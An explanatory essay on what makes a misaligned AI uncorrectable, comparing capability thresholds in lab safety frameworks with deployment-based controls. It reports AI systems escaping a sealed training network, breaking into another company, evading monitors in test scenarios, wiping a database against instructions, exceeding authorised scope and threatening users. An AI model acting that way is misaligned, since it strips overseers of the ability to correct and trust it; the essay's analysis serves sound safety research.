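# Deployment or Intelligence: What Makes a Misaligned AI Uncorrectable

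## What it takes to correct an AI system already in use

An AI system is misaligned when it behaves, or tries to behave, in ways that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Correcting such a system means retraining, restricting, replacing or switching it off after someone has found the fault. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) observes that discussion of loss of control mostly concerns takeover by highly capable misaligned systems, which would outwit or overpower anyone who tried to correct them. On a rival view, the danger arises earlier, from how people deploy a system: how many copies run, what those copies can access, and who has come to rely on them.

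Misalignment does not require a very advanced system. Developers train large AI models on data and feedback, and they cannot fully predict how the models will behave. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two ways misalignment arises. First, a developer may reward an imperfect substitute for the real aim. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human graders that an answer was right, but no better at getting it right. Second, a model may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Bengio and colleagues also classify an early version of a leading chatbot as misaligned because it told one user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them, and nobody had intended such output.

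An AI system's capabilities are what it can do under good conditions, regardless of what anyone allows it to do. A person who can drive keeps that ability when someone else has the car keys. Affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system's surroundings give it. For the driver, these are the keys, a car with fuel in it and an open road. This definition of affordances comes from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, which gives the example of a trained model in cold storage. The model is able to chat, but it cannot chat with anyone until an engineer loads it onto a computer. One affordance can also lead to another. In another of the paper's examples, a model that is bad at adding six-digit numbers can use web access to find a calculator, which extends what it can achieve without changing its underlying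 ability.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. This definition follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it includes cases where people could later regain control, as a driver might after skidding on black ice. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that the first *International AI Safety Report* set a stricter test, which also requires that people have no clear path to regaining control.

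### The steps of a correction

To correct an AI system already in use, people have to notice the odd behaviour, believe that it is a fault, decide to act, apply the fix to every copy, and put in place a fallback, human or machine, that can take over the work. Engineers and managers have drawn similar sequences for decades. Chin and colleagues reduce them to a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) borrow from incident response and divide the work into four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up.

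Developers cannot notice every problem with an AI system before release. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) explains that even strong risk assessments may miss some dangers, and that later integrations, improvements and uses of a model can add new ones. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Much of the noticing therefore falls to people who watch the system in use, and they have blind spots. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that cuts routes based on data from its timetable app and so overlooks elderly passengers, who seldom use the app. An AI developer who studies only the traffic through its own servers similarly overlooks copies that run elsewhere.

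Believing that the model is at fault is a separate step because the cause of a problem is rarely obvious. One strange answer looks like a user's mistake or a network problem, and it may take fifty before anyone suspects the model. Even then, the people who believe the model is at fault may not have the authority to act. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had correctly identified the risk that its rubber seals would fail in the cold, but NASA's managers launched anyway under schedule pressure. AI companies have their own reasons to hesitate, and O'Brien and colleagues include harm to the company and coordination problems among them.

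Once someone decides to correct a system, the developer can restrict particular users, cap how often they call the model, remove a feature, forbid a use, or, most drastically, shut the model down. Sharkey and colleagues use the term "AI system" to include the standing instructions and databases that a developer adds to the trained parameters, and changing these is enough to fix some faults. All of these remedies require that the developer still runs the model or can reach the machines that do.

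The fallback comes last in the list, and organisations easily forget it. If switching off an AI system leaves a dispatch office unable to dispatch anything, the dispatchers will resist, whatever the system does. Passive persistence means that a faulty system stays in use because people keep it or cannot reach it, without any action by the system, whereas active resistance means that the system itself acts to avoid correction.

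### Failing to detect and failing to intervene

Correcting an AI system already in use can fail in two ways. In a detection failure, nobody notices the fault, or nobody believes it exists, in time to act. In an intervention failure, people know about the fault but cannot correct the system in time, or cannot correct every copy. A failure caused by slow decisions counts as an intervention failure, because people already know about the fault.

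Either can happen without the other. Suppose a firm sells dental practices an AI system that files patient records and keeps storage costs down. After an update, the system begins to delete old X-rays that it should have archived, because the firm had rewarded low storage costs in training, and deleting files lowers those costs without serving the firm's real aim.

In one version, the system runs on the firm's own servers and an engineer could switch it off within the hour. But dentists seldom open X-rays that old and the monthly bill is falling as promised, so nobody checks and the firm sees no reason to switch it off. In another version, a dentist notices the missing X-rays on the second day and the firm accepts her report that afternoon. But the software runs on computers in the practices, many of which block remote access, and the firm has no way to stop it there. The system has the same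 ability in both versions, and it doesn't hide anything or resist anyone in either.

### Time and coverage

The bookkeeping that follows comes from no source. It is a device of this account for putting unlike cases, a chatbot and an aircraft for instance, on the same footing. A correction succeeds if two conditions hold:

detection time + decision time + withdrawal time < time until the harm is irreversible

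coverage ≥ the share of copies that the correction must reach

Detection time runs from the start of the faulty behaviour until the people responsible believe there is a fault. Decision time runs from then until they choose a remedy. Withdrawal time runs from that choice until the remedy has reached every copy it will reach and the fallback is working. Coverage is the share of running or stored copies that the remedy reaches.

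In the dental firm example, suppose 1,000 practices each run one copy of the system and overwrite their backups after 30 days. A deleted X-ray can then be recovered only for 30 days.

| Invented case | Detection | Decision | Withdrawal | Total | Deadline | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction works | 10 days | 2 days | 3 days | 15 days | 30 days | 100% |
| Fails on detection | 41 days | 1 day | 1 day | 43 days | 30 days | 100% |
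| Fails on coverage | 2 days | 1 day | 4 days | 7 days | 30 days | 70% |

In the middle row, the firm acts almost immediately after detecting the problem and reaches every practice, but the first X-rays still cannot be recovered. A faster off switch would not have helped, because detection alone took longer than the 30 days. In the bottom row, the firm finishes with 23 days to spare, but 300 practices run copies it cannot reach, where the deletions continue.

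The share of copies a correction must reach depends on the harm. Each dental practice loses only its own records, so correcting 70% of copies spares roughly 70% of the practices. If a single uncorrected copy could cause all the harm, say by giving anyone who asks a recipe for a dangerous pathogen, correcting even 99% would not be enough.

The people in charge control some of the terms long before any fault appears. Detection time depends on how often anyone checks. Chin and colleagues describe a guard who passes a door every three minutes, which leaves an intruder two and a half minutes unobserved. A firm that audits its records once a quarter may take a quarter to find a fault. Rules agreed in advance about who may order a shutdown, and on what evidence, shorten decision time. The closest match in the literature to the two conditions is Chin and colleagues' discussion of delay and reach,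 which they class as shortages of capacity. Their examples are a thermostat that runs once a day and a fire hose too short to reach from the hydrant to the burning building.

This accounting simplifies a good deal. Harm often builds up gradually with no single deadline, so any cut-off date is a judgment. The terms also affect one another, since a hasty withdrawal without a fallback can itself do harm. Still, the accounting requires anyone who calls a system "uncorrectable" to specify which term is too long or which copies are out of reach.

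### Uncorrectable by whom, and at what cost

In the bottom row of the table, the firm has no options left, but any of the 300 dentists could easily uninstall the program. Whether those copies are uncorrectable therefore depends on who has access to the computer. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they conclude more generally that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level.

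Their running example is a delivery company. If a driver steals a truck and its parcels, the company loses control of those parcels to the driver. If a driver skids off the road, he loses control of the truck, but the company can send another and still deliver on time. If an earthquake stops most of the drivers, the company as a whole loses control.

The Titanic disaster escalated in the same way, one level at a time. If the iceberg had ruptured only four watertight compartments, the ship would have stayed afloat and probably reached New York. It ruptured five, and the ship sank. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably have survived and arrived late. The lifeboats were the fallback, but there were too few, and well over half the passengers died.

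The word "uncorrectable" also leaves out how much harm and expense correction can involve. Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Of 40 scenarios in the literature, they found 12 concrete enough to plot. Four ended in irreversible outcomes, such as human extinction. They call the other eight bounded, meaning very damaging but possible to contain, though perhaps at great expense. In one bounded scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, against resistance, and recovery is slow. With only 12 cases, and rough estimates of economic damage standing in for severity and persistence, the proportions mean little. But they suggest that people often call a system "uncorrectable" when correcting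 it is possible but would involve more harm or expense than anyone wants to accept, and that this burden falls on particular people.

### Ability or deployment

One position holds that ability decides whether correction is possible. People can switch off a system that cannot plan, deceive or copy itself, even if doing so is awkward. As capability grows, each step of correction gets harder. A system that can tell a test from real use may show its faults only where nobody is looking, so they take longer to detect. One that argues well can delay a decision, and one that is skilled at breaking into computers may place copies where no correction reaches. A sufficiently able system could also talk or hack its way past limits on deployment. Stix and colleagues collect definitions of loss of control, including one from a 2024 policy plan by Harris and colleagues that describes a system "so capable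 that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". Writers who hold this view differ over how much ability is needed. Some say it takes superintelligence, and others say only a sufficiently capable machine. The natural policy is to measure ability and require stronger safeguards above a stated level, as the leading laboratories do in their safety frameworks.

The other position holds that deployment determines whether an AI system can be corrected, whatever its ability. A mediocre system can be impossible to correct if thousands of strangers hold copies, if a hospital cannot run without it, or if it has authority to act faster than anyone can check. A far abler system remains correctable if it runs on a single machine with no network connection and staff can do its work by hand. Chin and colleagues support part of this position, arguing that people can lose control through AI behaviour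 far below superintelligence, even if the AI system gains no control itself. Sharkey and colleagues support another part by treating wider distribution as an increase in what a system can do, even though its underlying ability is unchanged. Stix and colleagues propose governing deployment context, affordances and permissions directly, though as a complement to measuring capability, because researchers do not yet agree which capabilities matter or how much of each would be too much. In its strong form, the position implies that safety planners should first count a system's copies and the people who depend on them.

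## Capability thresholds in the laboratories' safety frameworks

The leading AI laboratories began their safety planning with what models can do. In its published safety framework, each company lists the abilities it considers dangerous, sets a level for each, called a capability threshold, and says what it will do when a model reaches that level. Anthropic issued its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed late that year and Google DeepMind in 2024, and all three have since rewritten theirs.

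### What the thresholds are and what crossing one triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has two thresholds that bear on loss of control. Anthropic will treat the first, on automated research, as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research plausibly explains much of the change. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two normal years, so if effective scale normally increases ninefold in a year, it would increase 81-fold. At this level, AI systems might produce much of the analysis behind their own risk assessments and might be able to tamper with the evidence.

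The other threshold concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a system could influence how developers train its successors and judge their safety. The first two conditions describe how people use the system, so Anthropic titles the column "Capability or usage threshold".

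Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Version 3 of its safety framework, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and recommends that any developer past a threshold make a strong argument that its systems are safe. It promises to delay its own work in only two situations. In one, it has a model past the automated-research threshold, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show the risk is contained, and it cannot yet match them. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

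Anthropic's reason for retreating from hard commitments is that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote that he expected the retreat to upset people, and pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy. In practice, then, crossing a threshold requires Anthropic to explain itself, but only sometimes to pause.

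OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies for this treatment only if the harm it threatens is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A model at High needs safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards fit for that level.

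The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, has separate tiers for loss of control. OpenAI wrote it to satisfy Californian and European rules.

| Tier | Ability to do the work | Ability to escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks reliably, but below the level of human experts | Deceives in narrow scenarios, under heavy prompting |
| 2 | Broadly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
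| 3 | Beats the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the risks of self-improvement. The right-hand column describes a growing failure of detection. At tier 3, the people in charge could no longer trust their own evidence that nothing was wrong. Before release, OpenAI runs many tests that stand in for the dangerous abilities, and may also have experts attack the model and outsiders evaluate it. A weak result can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a strong result does not prove that it has. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since better tools and techniques may later draw more out of it. If the risk that remains after safeguards is too high, OpenAI does not deploy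 the model.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and uses "early warning evaluations" to spot a model that is approaching one. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) includes levels for AI systems that speed up or automate AI research. It also takes an exploratory approach to misalignment, with two levels. At the first, a model knows enough about its own situation, and is stealthy enough, that DeepMind could not rule out its undermining human control without further safeguards. DeepMind proposes automatic monitoring of the model's written reasoning as the safeguard. At the second level, that monitoring would no longer be enough, and DeepMind had not settled on a solution.

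### Astra at the Critical level

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, its top tier, in cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this tier if, given tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. The tier also matters for misalignment, because cybersecurity is the only category in the *Preparedness Framework* that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted.

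On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). Eleven days later, it was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

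OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the run on 28 August. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. Two days later it began a staged release to selected customers.

OpenAI acted on a suspicion that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, before it had proof. It could do so with little disruption because no customer yet depended on the model. But it is unclear how much of the response was due to the threshold, because in July, OpenAI agents under test had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, which gave OpenAI a separate reason to tighten its controls. The break-in also came weeks before OpenAI warned that Astra might be at Critical, so the threshold did not provide the early warning it was meant to.

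### Why ability might put a system beyond correction

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the strongest argument for worrying about ability. Engineers normally learn from failure. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers can do so only while a misaligned system is too weak to stop them from changing it. Once a system could kill everyone and resist correction, its makers get no second attempt. Any method for making such a system safe has to work the first time, although its inventors could only have tested it on weaker systems. The book compares this to launching space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but can seldom repair in flight.

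Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers train AI models rather than write them line by line, so a model ends up with whatever aims training happens to produce. The modest version of this claim has good support, including the experiment with the moved coin. Their argument needs a stronger version, that a far more capable system would almost certainly pursue aims that leave no room for people. Nobody has built such a system, so the stronger version has to be inferred from weaker systems, and critics can accept the coin example without accepting the conclusion.

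The argument also assumes that a more capable system will hide its faults. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that OpenAI has found monitoring gets harder as models grow more capable. But a system that gets better at hiding its faults may not become more inclined to hide them.

A more capable system may also act faster than people can respond. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a gap in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address book, and gained limited internet access from a network that was supposed to be sealed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "Control Room" that can use the shared computing infrastructure to stop a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI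 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). That cuts withdrawal time to seconds as long as the developer holds every copy. Someone still has to notice the problem and give the order, so speed gives a system the greatest advantage where monitoring is weak.

The hardest step to test is the claim that a sufficiently able system would defeat any attempt to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reason by analogy with chess, where a beginner cannot predict the moves of a top chess program but can safely predict that it will win. Chess players start with the same pieces, however, whereas an AI system on an isolated machine starts with very few resources, and people decide how many more it gets. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would find openings its makers had overlooked, perhaps by persuading the staff who run it. The DNS gap was a small example of such an opening. This makes the claim plausible for systems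 far beyond human ability, but it does not show how far beyond they must be.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know where the line is either. They want an international halt to the development of superintelligence because nobody can locate the line by testing systems on the safe side of it. Optimists answer that ability grows in steps and that models fail in small ways first, as OpenAI's did in 2026, so developers have time to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that, however small the steps, some system will still be the first that could succeed, and that lessons from weaker systems may not carry over. Incidents involving weaker systems cannot settle this disagreement over how well the lessons transfer.

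Even so, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, accept part of the argument. InfoCom reports them as saying that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They propose a limit on how far superintelligence may surpass human ability, which developers could raise as they gain confidence in safety techniques.

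If the argument is right, some level of ability makes a misaligned system uncorrectable, but it does not follow that people can correct every system below that level.

### Measuring before release

Thresholds also have a practical justification that does not depend on superintelligence. Before release, every copy of a model sits on machines that the developer controls, so a correction can reach all of them. No hospital or dispatch office relies on the model yet, so nobody needs a fallback. The developer can test for weeks and does not have to foresee every use customers will find. Each of these advantages shrinks after release, and if the developer publishes the model's weights, it can no longer ensure that a correction reaches every copy.

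Capability thresholds work only if developers measure the right thing. Stix and colleagues complain of a lack of agreement on what that is, and it shows in the laboratories' own documents. In 2024, Anthropic downgraded its self-replication threshold to a checkpoint. In 2026 it rewrote its automated-research threshold more than once, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One revision dealt with the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow down, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold.

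OpenAI's proposed common limit relies on a simpler number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI would combine it with other evaluations. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. European law instead uses the amount of computation that went into training.

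Outside testers can ease the problem of trust. OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations access to its internal models and systems (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

A second difficulty is that a laboratory uses its models long before it releases them. Training can expose the outside world to a model, as it did in the September incident. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after that incident, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move the check from release to training and apply it whether or not the model has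 crossed a threshold.

### Whether risk follows general capability

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 leading models and found that ranking them by general capability does not also rank them by danger, so ability alone does not determine the risk. They borrow from criminology the idea that harmful conduct needs a motive, the means and weak control. For an AI system, these become misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion.

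Motive includes flattering users at the expense of the truth and protecting the system's own continuity. Capability covers autonomous work, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Evasion runs from recognising a monitor to sabotaging it. Huang and colleagues divide the three factors into 13 aspects, measure these with 29 tasks, average the results into factor scores between 0 and 1, and multiply:

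loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

Because the three factors are multiplied, a low value for any one of them lowers the overall score. A model rated 0.55 for each of motive, capability and evasion gets 0.17, while a model rated 0.9 for motive and capability but 0.1 for evasion gets 0.08.

The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. To test whether the scores predict failures, Huang and colleagues built 20 scenarios in sealed test environments, with 20 variants of each. In one, an agent short of memory could kill a competing program and pass this off as routine maintenance. A run counted as a failure only if the model carried out the dangerous act and an AI monitor missed it. Across the 13 models, the score and the average failure rate had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect. Within the four groups of scenarios, the correlation was weaker, between 0.51 and 0.64.

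Larger models, and models that reason at length before they answer, tended to score higher, but the ranking among the most capable ones did not follow capability. Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than the similarly capable GPT-5.2, which Huang and colleagues attribute to monitoring evasion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at recognising its situation but much less likely than Gemini to act against its monitors. Across all the models, scores averaged 0.71 for situational awareness and 0.21 for sabotage. Today's models can often tell that someone is watching but mostly do not exploit it, which bears directly on the argument from ability.

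Developers can also reduce the risk without making a model much less capable. Huang and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-27B on its three worst motives and told the monitor which tricks to expect. The failure rate fell from 0.32 to 0.22, and the retraining lowered the model's average on general benchmarks only from 86.2 to 85.7.

The scores are useful for comparing models but provide little information about absolute risk. No model scored above 0.17, yet Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of the simulated cases, so a score of 0.17 does not mean a 17% chance of losing control. The comparison is also rough. With only 13 models, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. The scenarios also combine the same aspects that make up the score, so some agreement between the two was likely.

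The word "motive" is also a problem because, in one scenario, the standing instructions told the agent to keep a hidden copy of a malicious program before deleting the original. An agent that complies may be obedient rather than misaligned. Evasion partly measures ability, since it includes skill at persuading another model and at finding the monitoring script among other files. The study is therefore evidence against using general capability as the only measure, but it doesn't show that ability is unimportant. It also can't compare ability with deployment, because Huang and colleagues gave every model the same scenarios, tools and monitor, nobody depended on a model, and no copy was out of reach.

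### Access and deployment in the frameworks

The laboratories take account of what a model can reach in their planning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, use by employees, and release to outsiders, and at each stage OpenAI judges whether its protections are enough for a model's "capabilities and access". During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring and allows no live internet access. As employees and then customers give the model more access, its alignment and system-level controls matter more. OpenAI also fits its safeguards to how it plans to release and distribute a model. For harmful manipulation, it considers monitoring after release more useful than testing beforehand.

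A model's conduct can also delay its release. OpenAI is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, until it meets the company's safety standards. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

So the laboratories do consider deployment as well as ability, but only some of its effects. Anthropic counts heavy reliance on a system towards its misalignment threshold because reliance gives the system opportunities for sabotage. The threshold does not account for the fact that the same reliance can make people refuse to switch off a faulty system. A developer that crosses the threshold has to argue that the system will not commit sabotage, but does not have to say how many copies the developer could reach or how its customers would manage without them. The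 dental firm's program is too weak to cross any threshold described here, even though the firm cannot reach every copy of it.

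## Apollo Research's proposal to govern deployment, affordances and permissions

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, recommend that developers and governments control an AI system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. They call this the DAP framework. For example, if the dental firm had let its program archive X-rays but never delete them, the practices would have kept their records, and nobody would have needed to measure the program's abilities first.

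They still think ability matters. A framework built on capabilities would be "intuitive and ideal", they write, but policymakers could not use one today.

### The case against starting from capability

Researchers disagree about which abilities a system would need to cause a loss of control. Stix and colleagues compared the lists that accompany two official definitions, one in the first *International AI Safety Report* and one in the European Union's code of practice. Both lists include deception, self-replication, AI research and awareness of its own situation. The report's list also includes hacking, persuasion and the ability to infer what people believe and want. The code's list includes power-seeking and resistance to changes of goal, which are behaviors rather than abilities.

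Researchers also disagree about what a given ability consists of. Many worry about "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a system's ability to keep itself running and spread without help, but they dispute whether such a system must be able to copy itself to be dangerous. Google DeepMind researchers first grouped deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims behind good behaviour, with other kinds of deception and persuasion, but a year later they treated it as a separate subject with its own subdivisions.

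Even when researchers agree that an ability matters, they cannot say how much of it is too much. In 2025, Anthropic set its threshold for automated research at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind set its threshold at AI having already made progress substantially faster than in the past. A model might speed up research a great deal without being able to do all of a junior researcher's work, and so cross Google DeepMind's threshold but not Anthropic's. Developers also tend to measure abilities one at a time, although two abilities just under their thresholds may be more dangerous together than one just over.

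All of this shows that thresholds are hard to set, not that ability matters little. Governing a system's surroundings raises a similar problem. Stix and colleagues leave open how to decide which deployment contexts are high-stakes and which affordances a given use strictly needs. The advantage of their approach is that permissions are easier to check than abilities. People can look up a system's permissions because somebody set them, but they have to infer its abilities from tests, which a model may recognise as tests.

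### Deviation, Bounded and Strict loss of control

Deviation is the third and lowest category on the scale that separates bounded from irreversible scenarios. It covers cases in which an AI system does some harm but people can easily stop it. For example, one coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when its user asked it only to find the cheapest one. On a broad reading of the European code, both cases are losses of control, because the users could not reliably direct the systems. Stix and colleagues reject that reading, partly because none of the scenarios they studied was so mild.

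Apollo Research built the scale from 130 works by academics, think tanks and governments. A passage counted as a scenario if it explained in some detail how events led to an outcome, and as a loss of control if it fitted any of four official definitions. Forty scenarios met both criteria, and 12 of them had enough detail to estimate the economic damage and be plotted. The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is at about $1.4 billion, the inflation-adjusted value of a threshold the US government used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data counts as a national event. Strict loss of control begins at an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

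| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Damage | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself and robs financial systems | The story mentions "billions of dollars" | $3 billion | Bounded |
| An email assistant slowly makes people anxious about writing to each other | One year's medical costs if US anxiety disorders rise by one percentage point | $6.3 billion | Bounded |
| AI systems black out power grids | 5–15% of US and EU electricity demand unmet for three months | $2.3 trillion | Bounded |
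| An AI system releases an engineered virus | 25–35% of humanity dies, at $50,000 a life | $120 trillion | Bounded |
| AI systems kill everyone | Average of total world wealth and an older estimate | $543.5 trillion | Strict |

"Bounded" therefore covers everything from an irritating email assistant to more than two billion deaths. The email assistant is the most instructive example for the dispute between ability and deployment, because it needs no great ability and doesn't resist anyone. It does damage because a large part of the population uses it and it takes years for everyone to notice the pattern, so the obstacle is detection.

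A more serious weakness of the scale is that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, which are different things, so all 12 scenarios lie on a diagonal line. The chart has no place for a fault that does modest harm but nobody can stop, such as the dental program on 300 computers the firm cannot reach, or for one that does enormous harm but is easy to stop. These cases would show whether deployment can make a weak system uncorrectable, but Stix and colleagues leave them to future research.

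### One email agent, with and without a permission

Stix and colleagues apply the framework to an agent that summarises and answers a user's email. Its designer proposes giving it access to the mail system, the calendar, the internet and the user's files, and permission to read, send and delete messages and to download attachments.

The designer begins with the deployment context, meaning what the AI system is used for and where. A system that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps to select targets are both in a military environment, but the stakes are much lower for the first. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would do severe harm and if complexity and short reaction times would let it spread. The main examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. Stix and colleagues would refuse some uses outright, such as direct control of nuclear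 weapons. They would also have the designer trace how a failure could spread to connected systems. An agent that manages an inbox full of newsletters and party invitations is in a low-stakes context, but the same agent is in a high-stakes one if a leaked message could endanger someone's life.

Next, the designer asks whether the task needs each affordance, what actions it makes possible, and how permissions could narrow those actions. The agent can answer email without browsing the web, so it loses internet access. Permissions follow least privilege, an established principle in computer security that grants only what the task requires. Archiving messages tidies the inbox as well as deleting them, so the agent loses permission to delete.

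Suppose the agent's developer rewarded it for keeping inboxes short, and it starts to clear away unanswered emails from the user's landlord. If it is allowed to delete emails, and the mail provider empties the bin after 30 days, the user has 30 days to notice. If it is only allowed to archive them, a user who notices in the fourth month can still find every email. The agent's ability and behavior are the same in both cases, and the user is equally slow to notice. Removing the permission to delete postpones the moment when the loss of the emails becomes irreversible, but it doesn't speed up detection, decision or withdrawal. It also doesn't undo other harm, such as missing a rent deadline given in one of the emails.

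Stix and colleagues suggest that the user approve each email before the agent sends it, because nobody can reliably unsend one. They also suggest confining the agent to one folder of files, showing it only whether the user is free or busy, and limiting its memory to the current conversation. They acknowledge that each restriction makes the agent less useful. A user who must approve 60 messages a day will also probably stop reading them.

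The worked example sets aside attackers who hide instructions in an email to hijack the agent. This is a large omission for an agent that reads messages from strangers. Bengio and colleagues describe such attacks as particularly hard to defend against, because the instructions arrive in material that neither the user nor the developer controls. The restrictions still help, because a hijacker gains much less from an agent that cannot delete and needs approval to send than from the original version.

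The framework from Stix and colleagues mostly limits what a faulty system can do before anyone corrects it, and offers much less guidance on how to correct it. They recommend emergency response plans in general terms, but their recommended steps do not include asking how many copies of the agent will run, whether its developer could reach all of them, or who would respond to a request to shut it down.

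### Where the term "affordances" comes from

Part of this gap opened when Stix and colleagues took their definition of affordances from the causal framework for auditing by Sharkey and colleagues, an earlier Apollo team that also included Stix. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* explains that anyone who wants to control an AI system's effects on the world has to act on the chain of causes that leads to them. That chain includes both affordances and ability.

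Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three senses of capability. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do with its current affordances. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using those affordances to obtain more, such as a calculator it finds online. New affordances expand only contextual and reachable capabilities, so they treat absolute capability and affordances as independent dimensions and want closer auditing as either increases. They also want an audit before anyone expands a system's affordances, including during training.

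Sharkey and colleagues list four things that determine a system's affordances. The first is how widely it is distributed, which includes how many people use it, how far it has been built into other systems, and whether the developer has published its weights. They also recommend tracking the weights of highly capable systems so that the location of every copy is known. The DAP framework keeps their definition of affordances, but its examples are mostly tools, such as email, code execution and cloud accounts. A planner who added distribution back to those examples would also have to ask about coverage.

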